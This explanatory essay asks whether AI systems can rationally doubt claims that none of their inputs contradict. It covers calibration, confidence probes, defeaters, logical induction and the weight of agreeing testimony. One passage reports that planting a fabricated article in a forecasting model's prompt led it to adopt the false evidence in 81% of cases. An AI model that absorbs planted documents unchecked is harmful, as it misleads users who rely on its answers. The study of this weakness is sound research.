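# Whether AI systems can doubt a claim that nothing in their inputs contradicts

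## What it means to doubt without being contradicted

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write more text. Nearly everything such an assistant can tell a user about the world comes from text written by people or other programs. The assistant can misread that text, or the text can be wrong. Errors in the text are harder for it to notice than its own misreadings, and they are hardest to notice when every writer has made the same one. Whether an AI system can doubt a claim that nothing it has read contradicts is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

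Suppose a user asks an assistant when Casio launched the F-91W, a cheap digital watch. The assistant searches the web and reads ten documents, which all give 1991 and mention no other year, so it answers 1991. Casio actually launched the watch in June 1989, but nothing the assistant has ever read gives that year. This hypothetical case is based on a real error. The watch's Wikipedia article gave 1991 from March 2009 until 2019, and a 2011 BBC article repeated the year, probably from Wikipedia. Enquiries to primary sources kept turning up 1989, but the error was hard to remove because the BBC is usually a reliable source.

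### Where a model's information comes from

A model's inputs are everything it receives from outside, including its training text, the prompt, and any retrieved documents or tool results. In training, a developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The model can't consult this text afterwards, but training leaves it more likely to continue text in some ways than in others. The prompt is the text the model is given when it answers, such as the user's question and the developer's instructions. Retrieved documents are pages that a search tool adds to the prompt.

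Retrieved documents can strongly influence a model's answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained to forecast news events from a set of articles. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the right answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they did not. Some of that gap may exist because easier questions are more likely to have articles that contain the answer. But the team also added one fabricated article to the prompt for each of 489 questions, and on 81% of them the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it.

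### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a probability between 0 and 1. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, but researchers have three main ways to get numbers from them that can serve as credences.

One possible measure of doubt is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Before each token, the model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probabilities of the four option numbers where the answer was due. The raw probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) were far too extreme, so the team divided all the scores by 4.1 before converting them, which shrinks odds of 1,000 to 1 between two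 options to about 5 to 1. Even after such a correction, the probability describes how the text is likely to continue. If the model has just read ten documents that contain 1991, "1991" is a likely continuation whether or not the date is correct.

Another way to detect doubt is to ask the model how confident it is. The model can state a percentage or hedge in words ("it was probably 1991"), and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats these as separate signals. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and had it pick one of ten confidence grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

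The remaining method examines the model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces while it works, rather than what it writes. Researchers collect many answers they already know to be right or wrong, record the activations behind each, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. This does not change the model itself. Training a probe requires someone to know the right answers beforehand, and how far to trust its readings is a separate question.

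These readings often differ, and there is no settled ranking among them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues found stated confidence the better guide in 2023, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probability did better on less common questions. The paper itself found that the better guide can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. Results also vary by language. Across seven models, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the two about equally good on an English knowledge test, but in African languages the average error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability.

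The error in that comparison is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model says "90%" on a hundred answers and seventy are correct, it is off by 0.2 on that group. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

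where n_b is the number of answers in the group and N the total.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second ability is measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Sarfati and colleagues tested a forecasting model whose forecasts came true 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence. A probe on the model's activations had less than half the calibration error of its stated confidence (0.044 against 0.093), but the two separated right from wrong equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76.

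Doubt is a drop in a system's confidence in a claim, or a refusal to judge whether it is true, that shows in what the system says or does. A low confidence reading on an internal probe does not count as doubt if the system still answers with no sign of uncertainty. But internal confidence can affect whether a system answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B the option of not answering, and pushed its activations along a direction that separates high from low confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

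### Three kinds of evidence against a belief

The ten documents are testimony: what others say or write, taken as a reason to believe it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, testimony stands beside perception and memory as a source of good but defeasible evidence, meaning that further information can defeat it. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which this happens. Rebutting evidence is evidence that the claim is false. A Casio press release from June 1989 announcing the watch would be rebutting evidence against 1991. Undercutting evidence is evidence that the grounds for the claim are unreliable, without showing that the claim is false. If the assistant learned that all ten writers had taken the year from one unsourced web page, it would have much less reason to believe 1991 and no reason to prefer 1989. (How much ten agreeing sources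 are worth depends largely on this.)

Higher-order evidence is evidence about whether one's own reasoning was sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the standard example, in which a pilot, Aisha, works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such sums at that altitude get them right only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, but it would be reckless of her to fly on as if nothing had changed. In the watch case, the equivalent would be a log showing that the assistant often takes a year from the wrong line when it reads many pages at once.

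This works differently from undercutting evidence. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall can still think she judged sensibly by what she had seen, whereas Aisha has to wonder whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion. Her news is also about her in particular, so a colleague on the ground with the same charts has no reason to doubt the sum, just as a second assistant with a clean log would have no reason to doubt its reading of the ten pages.

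Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change the original belief. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her reasoning may be impaired. Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could then do a series of such calculations, count each conclusion as a success because she believes it, and infer from this record that she was never impaired. The objection seems decisive for any system whose users act on its answers. If an assistant reports "1991, certainly" and adds that its date-reading is unreliable, the user has to work out how much to doubt the date.

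The assistant in the opening case read ten pages correctly and drew the natural conclusion, so checking its reasoning for mistakes would not uncover the error. Christensen (2010) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence* that ordinary new evidence, such as an updated weather forecast, shows that an earlier credence needs changing without showing that it was irrational to hold. Learning of 1989 would likewise show the assistant that its conclusion needs changing, but not that it had reasoned badly.

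### Five situations that are easy to confuse

When someone says a model "saw through" a false claim, any of several things may have happened. Varying the watch example helps distinguish them.

1. A source denies the claim. An eleventh document gives 1989.
2. No source denies it, but several claims that the assistant accepts cannot all be true. One of the ten writers mentions, in a story about something else, having worn the watch to an exam in 1990.
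3. The sources agree in a way that suggests copying. All ten documents are later than March 2009, and six of them contain the same oddly worded sentence.
4. The assistant knows that it has often been wrong on such questions. Of the last hundred launch years it gave for old electronics, thirty turned out to be wrong.
5. None of these holds. The ten documents are consistent with one another and with everything else the assistant has read, they show no sign of copying, and it has no record to consult.

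Only the eleventh document is dissent, an input that directly contradicts the claim. Once the assistant receives it, the assistant faces the familiar problem of choosing between sources. The harder question is what a system can do in the other four situations.

The exam story comes closest to dissent. Nobody could have worn the watch before it went on sale, so either the launch year or the story is wrong. But the writer never discusses the launch, and the assistant has to put the two claims together to find the conflict. Even then, the assistant can't tell from the conflict alone which claim is wrong, since people misremember which watches they wore to exams. The difference between denying a claim and conflicting with it is small when the inference takes one short step. It matters more when the conflicting claims are in different documents and the inference takes five steps.

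Signs of copying are undercutting evidence. A poor record is harder to classify. If the assistant was wrong thirty times because it misread its pages, the record is higher-order evidence in the strict sense. If it read them correctly but the pages were bad, the record is evidence that its sources are unreliable. Either way, the record gives a reason for doubt without adding any information about the watch. People often respond to such reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she still ought to lower her confidence somewhat and check her work.

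Confusing these situations leads to misinterpreted experiments. Suppose a model is given ten documents that date an event to 1991, but it answers 1989. Its training text probably contained the correct year. If so, the model had already seen the 1991 date contradicted during training, and its answer is not an example of doubt without contradiction.

### Useful doubt and indiscriminate doubt

An assistant could be sure to doubt the false date by doubting every date. The encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt contrasts Socrates with Descartes. Socrates was sure that he did not know what virtue was, but he trusted his means of finding out and kept most of his other beliefs. Descartes doubted a whole faculty, sense perception, and so every belief he had based on it. Doubt like Descartes' doesn't help a user who wants to know which of fifty dates to check, because it applies to all fifty.

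Doubt is useful to the extent that it falls more on false claims than on true ones:

P(doubt | claim is false) > P(doubt | claim is true)

A system's doubt carries no information about a claim if the system is as likely to express doubt when the claim is true as when it is false. Otherwise, the probability of doubt when the claim is false, divided by the probability of doubt when it is true, is the factor by which an expression of doubt should change a user's odds that the claim is false.

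GPT-4o appears to withhold wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. Forced to choose among four options, the model answered 63.7% of a thousand factual questions correctly. Kumaran and colleagues then ran the same questions with a fifth option, not answering, and a warning that it is better to be safe than sorry. The model withheld 56.6% of its answers, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%. If its underlying choices were the same in both runs (its original pick remained the top-ranked real option on 82% of questions), it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a factor of about 1.2. Roughly 40% of the withheld answers would then have been wrong, compared with 36% of all its answers.

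GPT-4o's token probabilities were more informative than this behaviour suggests. On the team's calibration questions, they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. But the model used them only loosely when deciding whether to answer. Its likelihood of answering rose gradually around 77% confidence, where a sharp cut-off would have been more selective. Newer models may well do better, but how often they doubt claims is still uninformative without knowing how often they doubt true ones.

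Doubting every claim equally can improve calibration. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested stated about 50% confidence on average and was right about 37% of the time, so subtracting 13 percentage points from every forecast would make its average confidence match its accuracy. The forecasts would stay in the same order, so the false ones would be no easier to pick out. Similarly, an assistant that learned to say "probably 1991" instead of "1991", and did the same for every other date, would convey its overall reliability more accurately but would be no closer to finding the mistake about the watch.

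## How reasoning alone can lower confidence

In the opening example, the assistant has read ten documents that agree on 1991 and has nothing left to look up. Only thinking about what it already has could give it a reason to be less confident. Some philosophers have objected that such doubt would be a pretence, and the usual theory of credences seems to rule it out.

### The demand for a reason

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), attacked Descartes' plan to begin philosophy by doubting everything. He argued that people start out with beliefs that it doesn't occur to them to question, which a rule to doubt everything can't remove. Someone who follows Descartes' method will go through the motions of giving up his beliefs and then formally recover them all, which Peirce compared to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole.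 A person may come to doubt something he used to believe, but then "he doubts because he has a positive reason for it".

Ludwig Wittgenstein makes a similar point in *On Certainty*, late notes published posthumously in 1969. He imagines pointing at a book and saying he can't be wrong that it is one, then asks what a mistake here would be like. Someone who has no idea how he could be wrong has nothing definite to doubt. In a passage on testimony, discussed in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Wittgenstein and On Certainty*, he is asked what grounds he has for trusting physics textbooks and answers, "I have no grounds for not trusting them." In another passage, he considers doubting whether a friend of many years is really that friend. Such a doubt would "drag everything with it", because he would have nothing firmer left to judge by.

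The assistant relies on its ten documents much as Wittgenstein relies on his textbooks. Both philosophers are convincing about doubt adopted by decision, such as doubting every date because of an instruction to do so. But neither argument requires the reason for doubt to come from outside. A student who notices that two of his beliefs conflict has a positive reason to doubt one of them, even though he has received no new information.

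### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing by thinking

Bayesian theory makes the objection more precise. A Bayesian reasoner's credences obey the laws of probability, and she changes them only when she learns something. On learning evidence E, her new credence in a claim H is her old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If she learns nothing, her credences stay where they are. She can't expect a fall in advance either, because her present credence is already the average of the credences she might end up with:

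P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose her credence in the 1991 date is 0.9 and she is about to search Casio's archive. She might expect a 90% chance of finding support, which would raise her credence to 0.98, and a 10% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 0.18. The weighted average is still 0.9. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same rule with a murder mystery, in which a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is guilty must already believe it today.

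A credence of exactly 1 cannot fall. If P(H) = 1, the probability that H is false and E occurs is 0, so P(H | E) = 1 for any E with nonzero prior probability. Someone who started out certain of 1991 would stay certain after reading a Casio press release from 1989. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised keeping 0 and 1 for logical truths and falsehoods. He named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who had begged his opponents to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

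All this assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what she believes. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners are unsure of the digit until they compute it, but they can settle it by thinking long enough, which they can't do for the result of a coin tossed in another room.

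The Bayesian argument shows that further reasoning is useless to someone who has already drawn every inference from what they know. People and language models have not done this, and their credences can be inconsistent in ways they haven't noticed.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

In one variation on the watch example, a writer mentioned having worn the watch to an exam in 1990. The assistant might then accept three claims:

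- The watch went on sale in 1991.
- The writer wore it to an exam in 1990.
- Nobody wore the watch before it went on sale.

Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in each and has never put them together. At most two of the three can be true, so the expected number of true claims is at most 2. The expected number of true claims is also the sum of the credences, which gives the limit

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ 2

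Suppose an AI assistant's credences in three claims add up to 2.7, and it then works out that the claims cannot all be true. Credences in three such claims can add up to at most 2, so the assistant has to lower its total by at least 0.7, and at least one claim has to end up at two-thirds or lower. The assistant can work this out without reading any new document.

Logic doesn't determine how to divide the 0.7 reduction among the three claims. All three could fall to 0.67, or the first two could stay at 0.9 while the third fell to 0.2. A natural method is to treat the three credences as independent and then condition on the claims not all being true, which lowers each from 0.9 to 0.63. If the starting credences differ, the lowest falls the most. For example, credences of 0.95 for the launch year, 0.6 for the exam story and 0.99 for the third claim become 0.89, 0.08 and 0.98.

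This result is discouraging because the launch year is the false claim. The watch came out in 1989, so the exam story may well be true, yet nearly all of the drop in confidence falls on that story. The assistant found a real conflict but resolved it in favour of the false year, because ten documents support that year and one anecdote opposes it.

More anecdotes would cast more doubt on the launch year. If the third claim is treated as certain and each story gets an independent credence of 0.6, two stories of wearing the watch before 1991 lower the credence in the launch year to 0.75, three lower it to 0.55 and four to 0.33. Peirce recommended this sort of reasoning because he thought an argument should resemble a cable, whose fibres can be very slender if there are enough of them, rather than a chain, which fails at its weakest link.

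A contradiction that involves more claims forces less doubt about each one. If ten claims can't all be true, coherent credences in them can add up to as much as 9. Ten credences of 0.9 are therefore coherent and don't have to change, even though at least one of the claims is certainly false. This limits the usefulness of coherence tests, including those that researchers run on language models. A contradiction among three confident answers is informative, but one spread over thirty may not lower confidence in any of them.

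### Rules for reasoners who haven't finished thinking

Philosophers often defend the laws of probability with a betting argument. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of the three claims should be willing to pay 90 cents per claim for a ticket that pays a dollar if that claim is true. She pays $2.70 for the three tickets and gets back at most $2, so a bookie can take at least 70 cents from her whatever the facts are. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that this standard is far too strict, since the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the customer doesn't.

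Ian Hacking had proposed a remedy in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). A person can know that p is true and that p implies q without knowing q, because she has never put the two together. Hacking therefore replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. The three credences of 0.9 are then acceptable until she sees that the claims conflict. Once she does, their sum can't exceed 2, so she has to lower at least one. Her confidence falls for a good reason, although she has observed nothing new. But Hacking's rule doesn't specify what credences she should have while she only suspects a conflict, and most interesting cases are of that kind.

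The statistician I. J. Good called credences that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". His favourite illustration was chess, where the rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, and both players can see the whole board. A player's estimate of White's chances still rightly changes as she looks further ahead, and so does a chess program's. Good also considered the time that thinking takes, since a player on a clock has to decide whether another minute of analysis is worth it. An assistant's confidence can likewise differ between a quick answer and a long calculation, and both levels of confidence can be reasonable given the amount of thought behind them.

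### A market that punishes incoherence

Logical induction is the most developed theory of how such credences should change. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.9 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares in it at 90 cents. A slow deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes more proved statements each day. Traders place orders based on past prices. Each trader is a program whose daily running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

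A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting as possible every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the deductive process has published so far. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing power can exploit its prices. In effect, this is the Dutch book argument with the bookies' computing power limited.

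In the three-claim example, once the deductive process has established that the claims can't all be true, a trader can sell one share of each at 90 cents. She receives $2.70 and will owe at most $2, so she is at least 70 cents ahead without knowing which claim is false. If the prices don't change, she can repeat the trade every day, and her profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep those prices.

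The team proved that a program can meet this standard, and that the standard alone guarantees several other properties. A logical inductor's credences settle in the long run and become fully coherent. It also learns patterns of logical relationship before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if a fast program can write down a long series of groups of seven claims, and exactly three claims in each group are true, the inductor's credences in each new group come to add up to about 3, even if it can't yet identify the three true claims.

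Unlike a Bayesian, a logical inductor can recover from unwarranted certainty. Its credences are prices in a market, and if someone set them all to zero on the 23rd day, it would still meet the standard for logical induction, because that standard concerns profits over unlimited time. Its credence in a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. Like a Bayesian, though, it can't predict that further thought will make it less confident, because as it learns, its present credence approaches the average of the credences it expects to have later.

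The program is too slow to be practical. On day n it takes the first n traders from a list of all the permitted ones, gives each limited budgets, and merges them into one large trader. It then searches by brute force for prices at which this trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever claims turn out to be true. Those daily gains total less than a dollar however long the market runs, so none of the traders can exploit it. But to check a set of prices, the program has to go through every combination of true and false for the claims involved, and thirty claims have more than a billion combinations.

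The other difficulty is that nobody can calculate in general how long to wait for the prices to become reliable, even with faster computers. Such a calculation would provide a general method for finding out whether any given statement has a proof, by waiting that long and checking its price. Logicians have shown that no such method exists. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, offers it as a partial solution.

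This theory also does not fully address false testimony. Its results assume that the deductive process is consistent, and whatever that process publishes ends up with a credence of 1. If the ten documents were entered as established facts, the inductor's credence in 1991 would rise to 1. They would have to enter as claims with their own credences, and the theory offers little help in setting those. It does show that confidence can rationally fall without new observations, contrary to the simple Bayesian argument.

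### Learning from one's own mistakes

Some reasons for doubt don't depend on a contradiction. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in his new book but apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain, because every long book he knows of has had some. He appears to believe each statement, but also that they are not all true.

Treating beliefs as credences removes most of the paradox. Suppose the book makes 300 claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so he should be 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. Even if the claims couldn't all be true, his credences could consistently add up to as much as 299, and they add up to only 297. His doubt about the book as a whole therefore gives him no reason to lower his confidence in any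 single claim.

His confidence in each sentence should fall if his record turns out to be worse than he thought. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has defended a rule for such cases. If a person has a credence of x in a claim, and learns that claims she holds with that credence turn out to be true with frequency y, she should move her credence to y. Thirty of the assistant's last hundred launch years were wrong, in an earlier variation on the watch example. If it had been 95% confident in all of them, the rule would lower its confidence in 1991 to 0.7. (Whether it should obey the rule when its view of the particular case points the other way is a harder matter.)

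On its own, this lowers confidence in every launch year equally, so it doesn't show a user which dates to check. The record becomes more useful when the assistant can sort the answers into groups. Suppose 40 of the hundred answers rested on web pages that cited no source, and 24 of those were wrong, compared with 6 of the other 60. Confidence should then fall to 0.4 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Doubting only the first group would flag 80% of the false dates and about 23% of the true ones, so an expression of doubt would multiply the odds that a date was false by about 3.5. The assistant still can't use the record to identify individual mistakes within a group, and very small groups provide too little data to trust the frequencies.

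A record also depends on somebody discovering the mistakes. Logical inductors have the same limitation, because the theorem that guarantees them unbiased credences on a series of claims requires the answers to earlier claims to become available before later ones are due. If every document wrongly gives 1991, whoever marks the assistant's answers will probably mark 1991 as correct. The shared error will then count as a success, making the assistant more confident in the sources that misled it.

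### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

People often accept an explanation because it beats every rival they can think of. This method is good only if the right explanation is among the candidates, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best candidate may be the best of a bad lot. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford drew on the history of science to argue that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. One of his main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which held that the parts of a parent's body send out tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

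Thinking of a new alternative can lower confidence in an old theory without any new observation. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. When Einstein produced general relativity in 1915, the old measurements became evidence for it and against Newton's theory. This could never happen to an ideal Bayesian, because she would have been updating the probability of every possible theory from the beginning. Garrabrant and colleagues list this effect among the things a good theory of reasoning ought to explain, and don't claim that logical induction fully does so.

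The harder case is doubt before anyone has thought of the alternative. A reasoner can set aside some credence for "something I haven't considered". If she had 0.97 for 1991 and 0.03 for other years, setting aside 0.1 lowers her credence in 1991 to about 0.87 and leaves about 0.03 for the other years. But the odds between her candidates stay the same, and so does their order. She also can't update the reserved part properly, because she doesn't know what evidence an unknown explanation would predict. If she reserves the same share on every question, the result is close to the universal doubt that Peirce complained about.

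Stanford's argument applies mainly to theories about things that nobody can examine directly, where scientists rely on eliminating rival theories but can't list them all. It is much weaker where the possibilities are easy to list. Critics have replied that far more people are searching for alternatives now than in Darwin's day, and Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious about pursuing unusual ones. Either way, the argument identifies a kind of theory to be wary of, but not which theories of that kind are wrong.

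This applies to the watch too, even though anyone can list the years from 1980 to 2000, because the assistant inferred the year from the agreement of ten documents and may have missed another explanation for that agreement. In Peirce's example of this weakness, a doctor bleeds a man who is close to death from cholera, the man recovers, and the doctor concludes that bleeding helps. The inference is fair on that evidence, but it fails if one learns that cholera patients often recover suddenly and that the doctor knew of a hundred other trials and didn't mention them. An argument like this is good only if there is no further fact of the right kind, and the person making it can recognise this dependence without knowing what the fact would be.

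If an assistant asks itself why ten documents might agree on a false date, it could realize that one writer may have made a mistake and the others copied it. This is a specific reason for doubt, and the assistant can look for signs of copying in what it has already read.

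## What agreement among sources is worth

If the ten writers who gave 1991 each looked the date up separately, their agreement is very strong evidence. If nine of them copied the tenth, the nine copies add no evidence to the tenth writer's claim. The assistant needs some reason to believe any of the writers before it weighs those two possibilities, and philosophers disagree about what that reason has to be.

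### Whether trust needs a reason

Nobody in this debate thinks people could do without testimony. Even David Hume, after whom philosophers name the more demanding side, called learning from what others report "necessary to human life". Gelfert (2018) quotes the remark in *Testimony* to show that the dispute is mostly about how and when people learn from others.

Reductionists, who take the more demanding view, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these can't ultimately rest on testimony. A woman can believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because she has visited him after earlier announcements and seen the puppies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global and a local version. On the global version, she needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is very hard to get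 because she may have to rely on Bill's word to check Alice's, and on Carly's to check Bill's. Elizabeth Fricker's local version requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, so a hearer has to monitor speakers for signs that they are insincere or don't know what they are talking about. Critics reply that people are bad at spotting false testimony, and that three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked much of what they are told.

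Anti-reductionists such as Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another, with some sense of when not to, so testimony deserves the same default trust as eyesight. The usual objection is that this view permits gullibility. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would be odd because she knows nothing about what aliens write in notebooks or why.

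Lackey herself takes a middle position. The hearer needs some reasons of her own, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable.

An assistant that learns about the world only from text can do its own arithmetic, but almost every check it has on testimony is more testimony. On the reductionist view, it has no right to believe 1991, 1989, or even that Casio exists, so its doubt is as indiscriminate as Descartes'. On the anti-reductionist view, it may believe 1991 until it notices something wrong, such as the same odd sentence in six documents. On Lackey's view, its right to believe 1991 depends partly on whether the ten writers are reliable, and things look the same to the assistant whether they are or not.

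None of these positions is enough to identify the false date. Anti-reductionism seems the most workable for such a reader, but only in the stricter form that Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson defend, which also requires the hearer to watch for reasons to doubt. Here that includes looking for copying, because a reader that doesn't look for it will never have a reason to suspect it.

Children may be able to avoid this circularity. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that a small child can see that someone talking about a cat is looking at it, and so gets early evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know. He doesn't argue for this very strongly, and a system that has only ever received text can't start that way.

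A reader can estimate how accurate its sources are from how often they agree, without knowing a single right answer. Suppose two sources answer many yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 82% of the time, then each is right 90% of the time (or wrong 90% of the time, which would usually be easy to rule out). This method works only if the mistakes are unrelated. Two sources that copy from each other always agree, so the formula would give them perfect accuracy even if they were often wrong.

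### Adding up the reports

Take a yes-or-no claim and a starting credence of 0.5. Each source is right with probability a = 0.9, and sources err independently. A report in favour of the claim is then nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and for n unanimous reports the factors multiply:

P(n reports | true) / P(n reports | false) = (a / (1 − a))ⁿ = 9ⁿ

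Three reports give odds of 729 to 1, and ten give about 3.5 billion to 1. Nobody should be that confident about the launch date of a cheap watch. The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must be the assumption that the reports are independent.

The simplest repair is to add a probability c that all the sources repeat the claim whatever the truth, because of some shared failure. The likelihood ratio becomes

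L = [c + (1 − c)aⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − a)ⁿ]

and, with a starting credence of 0.5, the new credence is L / (L + 1). The table gives the results when c is 0.05, with the independent case for comparison.

| Unanimous sources | Accuracy 0.9, no shared failure | Accuracy 0.9, c = 0.05 | Accuracy 0.99, c = 0.05 | Accuracy 1, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
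| 10 | almost 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

When sources are 90% accurate, confidence peaks at three unanimous reports and then falls. Fifty such sources would all independently get the answer right only about 0.5% of the time, whereas the shared failure happens 5% of the time. So when all fifty agree, the shared failure is the more likely explanation. Its probability rises from 5% before any reports to 13% after three, 23% after ten and 95% after fifty.

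However many sources agree, the credence never drops below 0.5, because if the failure happened, the reports carry no information and the reasoner's credence stays where it started. Perfect agreement is therefore undercutting evidence and never evidence that the claim is false. L also can't exceed 1/c, which is 20 here, so no amount of agreement can raise the credence above about 0.95. To reach 0.99 from agreement alone, a reasoner starting at 0.5 would need to put the chance of a shared failure at about 1% or less.

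The model is harsh in one respect. It treats the shared failure as complete, as if someone had ordered the sources to say 1991. Ordinary copying is milder, because the original may well be right. If the 5% risk is instead that every source copied one original with 90% accuracy, ten unanimous reports give 0.99 and fifty give 0.91, and the figure settles at 0.90 as the number grows. Copying reduces ten sources to one, and the reader should then believe the claim as firmly as that one source deserves. In an earlier variation on the watch example, 24 of the 40 dates that rested on web pages without sources turned out to be wrong. If the ten documents all go back to a page like that, 0.4 is a better figure for 1991 than 0.95. (Whether language models discount agreement in anything like this way is a matter for experiment.)

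### Why unanimity can look suspicious

*Too good to be true* (2016), by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, is mainly about the decline after the third report. Their best example is the police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out the criminal from a line of people. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was there. When he was absent, 80% of them still picked somebody, so each innocent person in a line of six had about a 13% chance of being picked by any one witness. The team then assumed that 1% of parades are badly run, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that in those parades each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

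If a suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, confidence in his guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses unanimously identify him, then falls to 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen. Eyewitnesses are so unreliable that thirteen would almost never all pick the right man unless something steered them to him. Even if only one identity parade in ten thousand goes wrong, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

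Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. The stated reason was that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In the team's model, a conviction with at least one dissenting judge is much safer than a unanimous one, though they admit that judges talk to one another and so aren't independent.

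The accuracy figures for witnesses come from an experiment, but the 1% is a guess. The team suspect it is too low, because an official British inquiry had already noted that mistaken witnesses tend to pick the same person. A reader who doesn't know how often parades go wrong can learn from the model that confidence will start to fall at some point, but not where that point is.

The downturn occurs only if sources agree more often when the shared failure has happened than when they are working properly and the claim is true. If nobody ever gets a question wrong, working sources are unanimous too, so unanimity is no sign of failure, as the last column of the table shows. A thousand documents that place Paris in France are no more suspicious than ten. With 99% accuracy, the credence declines slowly and is still 0.93 with fifty agreeing sources. Ten matching launch years should therefore worry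 the assistant only if writers on old electronics often get dates wrong, as they do in the earlier variation, where thirty dates in a hundred were wrong.

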